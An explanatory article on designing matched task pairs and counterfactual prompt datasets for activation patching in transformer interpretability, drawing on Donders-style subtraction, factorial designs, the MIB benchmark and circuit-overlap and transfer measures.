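# Building matched task pairs to isolate mechanisms in neural networks

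## What is a matched task pair, and what can it separate?

A matched task pair presents one problem to a neural network in two forms, such as digits and words, English and Spanish, or text and image, and keeps everything else as similar as the forms allow. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use these pairs to separate two kinds of processing. Task computation turns a problem's content into its answer, whatever form the problem came in. Input-specific processing is what the model needs only because the problem came in a particular language, format or modality.

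A person can give a language model the sum 44 + 22 in digits or in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two"), or give a model that accepts images a picture of the sum on a white background. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models short calculations as text and as pictures.

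The model must read the three versions differently, working out that the first number is forty-four from a numeral, a string of letters or a patch of dark pixels. After that, one would expect the versions to share the same computation. The model has to represent two quantities and an operation, combine them and output 66, and none of this depends on how the sum was presented. Whether real models share this computation has to be tested. Training doesn't prevent a network from learning one adder for digits and another for words, and the models that de Varda and colleagues tested were far less accurate when the sums were in words.

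### The parts of a transformer

The models here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single digits or punctuation marks. Some models treat 44 as one token and others as two, while "forty-four" usually takes several. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the input is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so by the late layers the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers added.

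Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "=" can bring in information from the position of 22. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons becomes active for certain patterns in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active it is. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token it could produce next. The logit difference is the gap between the scores of two candidate answers, such as 66 and 22. It is a common measure of how much more likely the model is to produce one than the other.

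In all three models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, which go into the same layers alongside the vectors for the text.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of components, or of the connections between them, that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. To find a circuit, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace a component's value in one run with its value from a run on another prompt and measure how much the model's output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effect faster.

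Researchers use "circuit" more loosely than the definition suggests. Nikankin and colleagues score attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions, then keep the smallest top-scoring set that preserves over 80% of the model's performance when every other component receives its value from a different prompt. De Varda and colleagues score only MLP neurons and keep a fixed top 1%. They acknowledge that this list of the most important neurons does not show what procedure the neurons carry out.

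### Two pairings with different uses

A matched task pair keeps the problem and the answer the same but changes the form. A counterfactual prompt pair instead keeps the form and changes one feature, usually one that changes the correct answer. For example, De Varda and colleagues paired 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. Because only the sign differs, any internal difference between the two runs comes from the sign, and patching shows which of those differences switch the model's answer.

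People easily confuse the two because both compare what happens inside the model on a pair of prompts. A table with both kinds of change distinguishes them.

| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | 44 + 22 | 44 − 22 |
| **Words** | forty-four plus twenty-two | forty-four minus twenty-two |

The two cells in a row are a counterfactual prompt pair. Comparing them locates the components through which the operation affects the answer in that one form. The two cells in a column are a matched task pair. Differences between them are due to the form, and any processing they share may be independent of form. Cells on a diagonal differ in both form and operation, so a plain comparison cannot show which change caused a difference.

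Neither kind of pair can isolate a mechanism on its own. Suppose a model had the following four components, each either active (1) or silent (0).

| Component | 44 + 22 | 44 − 22 | forty-four plus twenty-two | forty-four minus twenty-two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active for the numeral 44 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active for the symbol + | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active for addition in any form | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
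| Active for any calculation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher with only the two digit prompts would find both the plus-symbol component and the addition component but could not tell them apart. Patching either one might push the model's answer from 66 towards 22, even though the plus-symbol component responds only to the symbol. With only the two additions, the researcher could not tell the addition component from the any-calculation component, because both stay the same across forms. Only the addition component changes with the operation and does so equally in both forms.

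The same point in arithmetic: let *a* be a component's activity, and take the effect of the operation within each form.

Δ(digits) = *a*(44 + 22) − *a*(44 − 22)

Δ(words) = *a*(forty-four plus twenty-two) − *a*(forty-four minus twenty-two)

The interaction is Δ(digits) − Δ(words). For the addition component it is (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0, and for the plus-symbol component it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A component that computes the task should have a large Δ in both forms and an interaction near zero.

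In real models, subtracting activity directly between formats is awkward because 44 and "forty-four" take up different numbers of positions. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the sign flip to score neurons within each format, then compared the top-scoring sets between formats. Their study uses all four cells, although its main comparison is between digits and words.

The design has two limits. First, a component that distinguishes addition from subtraction only when the problem is written in digits could be reading the plus sign, or it could belong to a second adder used only for digits. Both would produce the same row of ones and zeros. Second, the choice of counterfactual limits which components patching can find. Since 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 contain the same numbers, a component that only carries the quantity 44 has the same value in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, so it is left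 out of the circuit even if it is necessary for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead used a random prompt with a different answer as the counterfactual, which will usually change the numbers too.

### Subtraction in psychology and brain imaging

Linguists have long used the smallest version of such a comparison, the minimal pair. "Bat" and "pat" differ in one sound and mean different things, so English must treat *b* and *p* as distinct sounds. The two prompts in a counterfactual pair also differ in one way, and that difference has an observable effect.

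The idea of isolating a mental step by comparing two tasks goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders. His 1868 paper *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes") described adding a step to a simple reaction and measuring how much longer the reaction took. In one set of trials, Donders heard a vowel and repeated it as fast as he could. He took 201 milliseconds on average when he knew which vowel was coming and 284 when he did not. In a third version, he did not know which vowel was coming but repeated only one agreed vowel, so he had to recognise the sound without choosing among responses. That took 237 milliseconds. Subtracting the averages gives 36 milliseconds for recognising the vowel and 47 for choosing the response.

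Donders also ran these tasks with written vowels, which gives something close to a matched task pair, with the same vowel either heard or seen and the same spoken answer. When any of five vowels could come, letters added 170 milliseconds to the simple reaction time, about twice what sounds added. When he waited for a single agreed vowel, recognising a letter took hardly longer than recognising a sound. His explanation was that someone waiting for one letter can hold it in mind beforehand and only has to check for a match. If that is right, recognising a vowel was a different step in the five-vowel and single-vowel tasks, so subtracting one time from the other does not isolate the choice.

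Donders had seen the same weakness in Hermann von Helmholtz's estimate of the speed of human nerves. Helmholtz stimulated the skin nearer to and farther from the brain and subtracted the reaction times. Donders objected that this assumes the brain's own part takes equally long wherever the signal comes from. A person who does various things in a room will probably not spend exactly the same time there after entering by one door as after entering by another. Similarly, the processing that follows the input may differ depending on whether the input is digits or words.

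Brain imaging researchers began using subtraction in the 1980s. In *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988) measured blood flow in the brain while people processed single words. According to *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET*, participants passively viewed or heard the words, repeated them, or produced a related verb ("eat" for "cake"). Researchers subtracted the scan for a simpler task from the scan for a harder one and attributed the remaining activity to the added step.

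### Pure insertion and the factorial reply

That credit depends on an assumption called pure insertion, which is that adding a step neither changes the other steps nor triggers new ones. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* that this assumption does not hold for the brain, using object naming as their example. An area in the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognise objects. Retrieving a name does not by itself activate the area, but retrieving an object's name greatly changes the area's response to the object. Someone who subtracted "look at the object" from "name the object" could find activity there and mistake the area for a store of names.

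Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, raised the same doubt about reading. People silently retrieve the sound of a word when they see one, and this retrieval might boost a region's response to any letter string. A region that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters therefore might not be a "word-form area".

Their remedy was the factorial design, which crosses two factors and measures every combination. The neuroimaging lecturer Christophe Phillips teaches it with objects and colours that people either view or name (Phillips, in *Experimental Design*). Subtracting colours from objects gives the effect of object recognition, once during viewing and once during naming. Subtraction designs assume pure insertion, under which the two effects should be equal. The factorial design can test that assumption by measuring any difference between them, which is called an interaction,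 or "a difference in a difference" (Friston and Price, 2011, *Modules and brain mapping*).

In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (2003) listed three hypotheses that subtraction assumes: that the simpler task consists of the supposed steps, that the harder task consists of the same steps plus one, and that the steps' contributions add up. Subtraction tests none of them. One remedy is to add the same step to a different task as well. If M1 and M2 are the measurements without and with the step in the first task, and M3 and M4 are the corresponding measurements in the second, then M4 − M3 should equal M2 − M1. This equality is the zero interaction from the digits-and-words table, written in different notation.

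Sternberg also discussed an experiment that comes very close to a matched task pair for people. Pinel and colleagues had nine participants judge whether a number was larger or smaller than 65. The number appeared as a numeral (68) or as a French number name ("soixante-huit"), at three distances from 65. Number names slowed the judgement by 204 milliseconds, and closeness to 65 slowed it by 159. The effect of closeness differed between the two notations by only 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 20, so reading the number and comparing it behaved like separate stages. Posner's *Timing the Brain* (2005) describes the same additive pattern in an earlier experiment by Stanislas Dehaene, in which participants compared "3" or "three" with five.

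The brain scans from Pinel's experiment give less clear evidence than the reaction times. Most of the reported regions responded to either notation or closeness, and few responded to both. However, Sternberg pointed out that the closeness regions seem to have been selected only if notation did not affect their response, which would guarantee part of this result. When he analyzed the nine notation regions himself, he found an interaction between the two factors in two of them and an effect of closeness in a third.

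Imaging researchers also developed a way to search directly for what tasks have in common. Price and Friston (1997) looked for areas that were active whether people named words, objects, letters or colours, and found four, including the left thalamus and part of the left temporal lobe. They called this method cognitive conjunction and noted that it does not rely on pure insertion. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, combined it with a factorial design, using conjunction to identify what the tasks share and interactions to identify what is specific to one. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory*, a study of a patient with a selective memory deficit, still defended subtraction, concluding that its logic works, at least for short-term memory of speech sounds.

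For a transformer, the pure-insertion assumption would be that switching from digits to words changes the steps that read the numbers but not the steps that add them. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Contributions to the residual stream add up, but neurons and attention heads respond nonlinearly to the total, so traces of having read "forty-four" can change what a later neuron does with the same quantity. Researchers can test the assumption more directly than a brain scan allows by taking a component's value from the run on "forty-four minus twenty-two", putting it into the run on 44 + 22, and checking whether the answer moves towards 22.

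## How is a counterfactual dataset built so that only one thing changes?

Researchers can use activation patching on any two prompts, as in the test with "forty-four minus twenty-two", but the results depend on how the prompts differ. Building a counterfactual dataset mostly means controlling that difference across thousands of pairs.

### Activation patching step by step

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary", because John is the one giving. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and used it to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

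Patching needs a second prompt, usually one with a different answer. Here it could be the same sentence ending in "Mary gave an apple to", which makes the answer "John". Patching then takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves the value of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt and the researcher records the output.
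3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's value with the value saved from the clean run. Every later component then works from the changed value.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. Researchers call the second prompt "corrupted" by convention, but it is often as good a sentence as the first.

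The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The recovery score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6, so patching this one component restores 60% of the model's lost preference for "Mary". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Scores can be negative because some heads reduce the logit difference.

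Zhang and Nanda (2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*) and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) prefer the logit difference to probability. A head that makes every name more likely raises both names' logits, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Probability can also hide heads that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so on average no head could lower it by more than that.

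The logit difference can also be misleading when a patch damages the model. If the damaged model no longer favours either name, the logit difference is 0. In the example above, recovery would then be (0 + 2)/5 = 0.4, even though the patch restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' scores separately.

The same formula can measure a whole circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains when every component outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt.

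Researchers can also patch corrupted values into the clean run to see which ones break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean values into the corrupted run denoising, although neither involves random noise. The two methods can give different results. For example, a component C may give the right answer only if both A and B have their clean values. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run then does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting just one does nothing because the other is still clean.

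GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that these backups make the main heads look less important than they are on the standard patching measure. A low score on that measure therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

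### One prompt, several counterfactuals

Just as a comparison of 44 + 22 with 44 − 22 misses components that only carry the number 44, any counterfactual hides whatever it leaves unchanged. The formula for attribution patching shows why. If *a* is a component's value and *m* is the logit difference, then

estimated effect = (*a* clean − *a* corrupted) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

If a component is unchanged, the first factor is zero, so the score is also zero. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that deal with the person, but not ones that encode that the answer should be a country.

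The indirect-object task shows how much this matters, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out most of its mechanism. They found 26 attention heads that do most of the task. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John" so they copy "Mary" to the output. This second group carries two signals: which name is repeated, and where it stood in the first clause. Swapping the names in different places changes these signals separately.

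| Names in the prompt | Answer | Repeated name | Its place in the first clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | Mary | John | second |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Mary | first |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Mary | second |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | John | first |

This is a factorial design like those in brain imaging, and its two factors are the repeated name and that name's place in the first clause. Changing only the giver, as in "Mary and John … Mary", changes both factors, so patching finds heads that carry either signal without showing which one each head carries. Swapping the names throughout changes only the repeated name, while swapping them in just the first clause changes only its place. The answer is still "Mary" after the first-clause swap, so a recovery score has no gap to measure, but patching a value from one prompt into the other can still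 make the model answer wrongly.

Wang and colleagues used changes like these on the heads that detect the repetition. Patching in those heads' outputs from prompts where the repeated name was in a different place lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the steering heads did. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So these early heads pass on the repeated name's position and hardly anything about which name it was.

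All four prompts repeat a name, so comparing them cannot isolate a component that only detects that a name is repeated. To isolate one, the researcher can replace the second "John" with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Mary and John are now equally good answers, so the logit difference should fall towards zero instead of turning negative. Patching can then find the heads that depend on the repetition.

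This counterfactual cannot show what the model does before "Bob", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and every earlier value is identical in the two runs. It therefore misses what some heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do at the word just after the first "John". For their main search, they replaced all three names ("Alice and Bob … Charlie"), which can reveal this. That version changes the names and removes the repetition at once, so it finds more heads but shows less about what each of them does. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what components track, and wide ones for confirming that a circuit is complete.

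A researcher can instead add random noise to the starting vector for the second "John", leaving the prompt and the other words' starting vectors unchanged. The noise can destroy information about which name it is, that it is a name, and that it has occurred before, all at once. This method can therefore show that the model depends on this word, but not which property of the word matters.

### Why researchers moved away from noise

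Adding noise was once a standard way to corrupt a prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that models recall facts mainly in their early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda later tested whether that result depended on the kind of corruption. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added noise to the landmark's name or replaced it with another, such as the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the peak around layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to four times. Noise does not exaggerate effects predictably, so researchers cannot simply correct for it.

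Zhang and Nanda also examined how noise affected the model's internals on 500 indirect-object prompts. The name-mover heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the giver preserved this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Under noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the steering heads then fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (recovery 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text. If so, some of the effects that patching finds under noise come from a malfunctioning model.

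Their results also depended on which words they changed. When they swapped the giver, they found one of the three name-mover heads and three of the four steering heads. When they replaced the two names in the first clause with random names, they found all three name-movers and none of the steering heads. Either experiment alone would have given them a quite different circuit.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. Heimersheim and Nanda agreed the following year and wrote that noise had largely gone out of use. They also advised trying several counterfactuals.

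Some alternatives need no second prompt for each item. Researchers can set a component's output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to a constant chosen to do the least damage. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and it may not be neutral for the rest of the network. An average is safer, but it removes only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute it. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated.

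The choice of replacement also affects how good a finished circuit looks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing code documentation, found with counterfactual values. With average values instead, two of these circuits scored zero, while one in a different model still scored 0.92. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the replacement rule as part of what a researcher evaluates, along with the circuit.

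The counterfactual does not always matter this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how a protein model detects repeated segments, and compares four ways of altering the protein sequences. The choice of alteration affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they contained. Agreement across several counterfactuals is good evidence that a mechanism is not an artefact of one of them.

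### Keeping everything else equal

Making good pairs is slow. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *CircuitKIT* that this has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their software makes the corrupted half of each pair from a user's own data, and includes two methods that need no counterfactual.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the clearest example of current practice. It is a public collection of tasks, counterfactuals and scores for comparing interpretability methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had to deal with each of the following constraints when building it.

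The two prompts need the same number of tokens. If a replacement name takes two tokens where "John" takes one, every later word shifts by one position. A patch at a fixed position might then put a value computed at "gave" into the other run at "an". Number words are harder to match in token length than names.

Positions must also correspond across the dataset, because researchers average scores over many prompts, and the fifth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) addresses both problems by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and treating each span as one position. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another then count as the same position, although they differ in length.

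Answers should be single tokens, since the logit difference compares scores for the next token only. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in the benchmark is one token for every model they tested. They left Gemma and Qwen out of the search for arithmetic circuits because both models tokenize numbers one digit at a time. In a study of matched task pairs, the answers should be single tokens in both versions of the task, but 66 may be one token while "sixty-six" is several.

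Templates need to balance the position of the repeated name. If it always came second in the first clause, the data couldn't distinguish a head that tracks repetition from one that tracks second position. Using varied templates helps with this, and MIB uses 43 sentence templates for indirect objects and six for arithmetic.

Variety can also hide differences, though, because most methods average over the whole dataset and return a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit they found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions.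 Nearly all its connections came from one or other of the separate circuits, even though its scores made it look like a good explanation of both tasks. For the same reason, a researcher who pools digits and words before looking for a circuit may get one faithful circuit that contains two mechanisms.

The test items should be new. MIB divides its indirect-object templates, names, objects and places into separate groups for training, validation and testing, so that a circuit cannot score well just because it suits certain names. MIB also keeps one test set private.

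Each prompt also needs a fixed counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent", so two groups that write their own counterfactuals may measure different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a common form of attribution patching was sensitive even to which names appeared in the indirect-object prompts, although the names are irrelevant to the task.

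Finally, the model has to be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of MIB's multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is little point in looking for a circuit for this task in that model. Researchers often drop the items that a model gets wrong, which can bias a comparison between two forms of a task if one is harder.

Both forms in a matched task pair also need the same kind of counterfactual. If a researcher flipped the sign in the digit prompts but changed the numbers in the word prompts, the circuits found for the two forms would differ even if the model used one mechanism for both.

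### The MIB tasks and what they have shown

MIB has four main tasks, each with several kinds of counterfactual. The table gives one for each.

| Task | Original prompt | Counterfactual | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | After Nick and John spent some time …, Nick offered a nail to | The second "Nick" becomes "Bob" | John → no single answer |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is | The sum of 42 and 29 is | 91 → 71 |
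| Multiple choice | Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat? (D. pink) | "Pink" moves to option C | D → C |
| School science (ARC) | How does a tiger get stripes? (D. from its parents) | The options have the letters D, H, M, E instead of A, B, C, D | D → E |

The science questions don't share wording, so Mueller and colleagues changed only the order and labels of the answer options. The arithmetic set also has narrower counterfactuals that change one digit or whether a digit carries over.

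Changing two things at once can help in the part of the benchmark that tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside the model. Suppose the original prompt has options A, B, C and D with the answer at D, and the counterfactual has E, Z, F and L with the answer at F, the third option. A researcher patches a value from the second prompt into the first. The model should then output C, the third of its own options, if the value carries the answer's position, and F if it carries the answer's letter. If the counterfactual had only moved the answer to C, both explanations would predict C. The aim is for rival explanations to predict different outputs, and changing a single feature is only the most common way to achieve that. In all three models that Mueller and colleagues tested, their most successful method found the position at its best layer, with the predicted output in at least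 91% of cases.

The same approach can also fail to find what researchers expect. A person adding 17 and 25 carries a one from the units to the tens, but adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If a model stores the carry separately, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of this in Llama and nothing better than chance in Gemma. These models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry in a form the methods could not detect.

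The other part of MIB compares methods for finding circuits. Its main distance score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, attribution patching of connections scored 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages, while random circuits scored 0.75. Counterfactual values beat averages for every task and ordinary model in this comparison. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is partly because the benchmark also tests the circuits with counterfactual values. In an extra model they trained to contain a known circuit, averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are therefore a weaker reason to use counterfactuals than the control they give researchers.

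A 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the same tasks and counterfactuals. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best entries cut the distance for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. But one of the strongest entries did worse than ordinary attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. Because all the methods used the same counterfactuals, these differences come from the methods. Seth and colleagues note that switching the replacement rule can reverse the order of methods, so the ranking might change under a different rule.

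### Older datasets that test behaviour

Language researchers were building closely matched prompts before activation patching became common, mostly to test models' behavior rather than their mechanisms. Linguistic minimal pairs, such as those in the BLiMP dataset, match a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one ("the cats sleep", "the cats sleeps") to test whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For contrast sets, experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually to change the correct answer. A model that has learned a shortcut instead of the task tends to miss the change.

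Counterfactually augmented data is instead made for training. People rewrite a text just enough to change its label, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. A classifier trained on both versions is less likely to rely on words that just happen to be common in positive reviews. CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, is closer to interpretability work. Its editors changed one aspect of a review at a time, such as the food or the service, so that researchers could measure how much that aspect affects a model's output and check whether explanation methods estimate that effect correctly.

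Since these four kinds of dataset compare only outputs, the two versions don't have to match token by token. An edited review can be longer than the original, which would make it harder to use for patching. In CausalGym, researchers use the linguistic pairs to intervene on a model's internal values and check whether its choice between two continuations changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues count CausalGym among the forerunners of MIB, with a narrower range of tasks.

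## How do researchers measure whether two versions of a task share a mechanism?

Suppose a researcher has found one circuit for sums in digits and another for the same sums in words. They can check whether the circuits contain the same components, whether one circuit can perform the other's task, or whether a value copied from a run on words still works in a run on digits. These comparisons support different claims, and two circuits can score well on one and badly on another. The measures below go roughly from weakest to strongest.

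### Overlap

Overlap is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 if the circuits have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Large circuits share some components by chance, so a raw overlap means little without a baseline. Suppose a model has *N* components, and A and B are random sets holding fractions *a* and *b* of them. On average, *abN* components are in both sets. The number in either set is *aN* + *bN* − *abN*, because adding the two sizes counts the shared components twice. Dividing one by the other gives

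chance overlap ≈ *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*)

The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. For random circuits of those sizes, chance overlap is 0.0105 / (0.22 − 0.0105) = 0.05. Nikankin and colleagues estimate the baseline by drawing random circuits, then rescale:

normalised overlap = (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance)

A raw overlap of 0.20 would become 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.16.

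This formula uses 1 as the maximum overlap, but circuits of different sizes cannot reach it. Even if the picture circuit contained every component of the text circuit, their overlap would be only 0.07 / 0.15 = 0.47. Replacing 1 with that ceiling in the formula changes the score for a raw overlap of 0.20 to 0.15 / 0.42 = 0.36, more than twice the original score. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger picture circuits to the greater number of positions in a picture, so the low ceiling may have little to do with how the model solves the task. They also calculate overlap separately for heads and neurons and for different parts of the prompt, and each comparison has its own ceiling.

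De Varda and colleagues make all their circuits the same size by keeping the top 1% of neurons in every format, which puts chance overlap at about 0.005. Their digit circuits had an average overlap of 0.145 with the English circuits, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian, or roughly 29, 16 and 14 times chance. Two sets of equal size with overlap *J* share 2*J* / (1 + *J*) of their members, so at an overlap of 0.145, about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other.

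Even when the sets being compared are the same size, researchers still have to choose that size. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the top neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems, using many cutoffs. The three-way overlap rises to a peak and then falls as the sets grow to include lower-ranked neurons. The paper attributes this to a small core of important neurons that all three formats use, with less important neurons being more specific to a format. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different overlaps just because one kept more neurons. Chance overlap also grows with size, reaching 0.33 for two random circuits that each contain half the model. Reporting overlap at a range of sizes, along with the overlap expected by chance at each, is safer.

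Circuit searches are also noisy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran their search three times on each kind of input for the same task, and the circuits differed between runs. The overlap between repeated searches on one version of a task is therefore a more realistic ceiling for the overlap between two versions than a perfect score of 1.

High overlap shows only that the two versions of the task rely on the same parts of the model. A shared neuron might respond to the size of a number in one version and to its spelling in the other. Conversely, a model could have two copies of one mechanism in different neurons, and their overlap would be zero.

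### Correlation between importance maps

Overlap uses only whether each component made the cutoff. A researcher can keep more of the information by correlating the importance scores themselves. If component *i* has the score *xᵢ* for digits and *yᵢ* for words, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)(*yᵢ* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)² · Σ(*yᵢ* − ȳ)²]

Suppose five heads score 8, 4, 3, 0 and 0 for digits and 8, 3, 4, 0 and 0 for words. If each circuit keeps the top two heads, the circuits share one of the three heads that appear in either, for an overlap of 0.33. The two sets of scores are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98, but the overlap is low because the second and third heads swap ranks.

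Correlation can also take account of sign, which matters because a head that helps with digits and hurts with words is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues use the absolute value of each score, so a head can be in a circuit whether it promotes or suppresses the correct answer. If the first head in the example scored −8 instead of 8 for words, the absolute values would be unchanged, but the correlation between the signed scores would be −0.59.

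Some components matter for almost any prompt, which raises the correlation and overlap between unrelated tasks. A useful baseline is therefore a task that should have little in common with the matched pair. For example, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares circuits for three-term arithmetic in digits and in number words with circuits for language tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. If the digit circuit were as similar to the verb circuit as to the number-word circuit, its similarity to the number-word circuit would not be evidence of a shared arithmetic mechanism.

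Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide differences between individual problems. De Varda and colleagues therefore calculate what they call loading. For each word problem, they add up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit:

loading(problem) = Σ score(neuron, problem), over all neurons in the digit circuit

This gives one number per problem, so they can check whether the model is right more often on problems that rely on the digit circuit. Rai and colleagues also work with individual examples, grouping those with similar attribution patterns before looking for circuits. They hypothesize that each group uses a separate mechanism, then test this by measuring transfer.

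### Transfer of a whole circuit

A transfer test checks whether the components found on one version of a task are enough to perform the other version. Researchers measure this by faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit preserves, written *F*(C, T) for circuit C on task T. To test transfer from digits to words, they run the model on word problems with only the circuit found on digit problems intact.

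The result needs comparing with the score of the circuit found on words. If the digit circuit has a faithfulness of 0.60 on word problems, that is poor when the word circuit scores 0.90 but very good when it scores 0.62. Rai and colleagues calculate this shortfall:

shortfall(A → B) = *F*(C_B, B) − *F*(C_A, B)

Researchers count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which they estimate by resampling.

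Rai and colleagues applied this test to 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of the indirect-object sentences. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, neither did in 7, and only one did in the other 86. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 on that task to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

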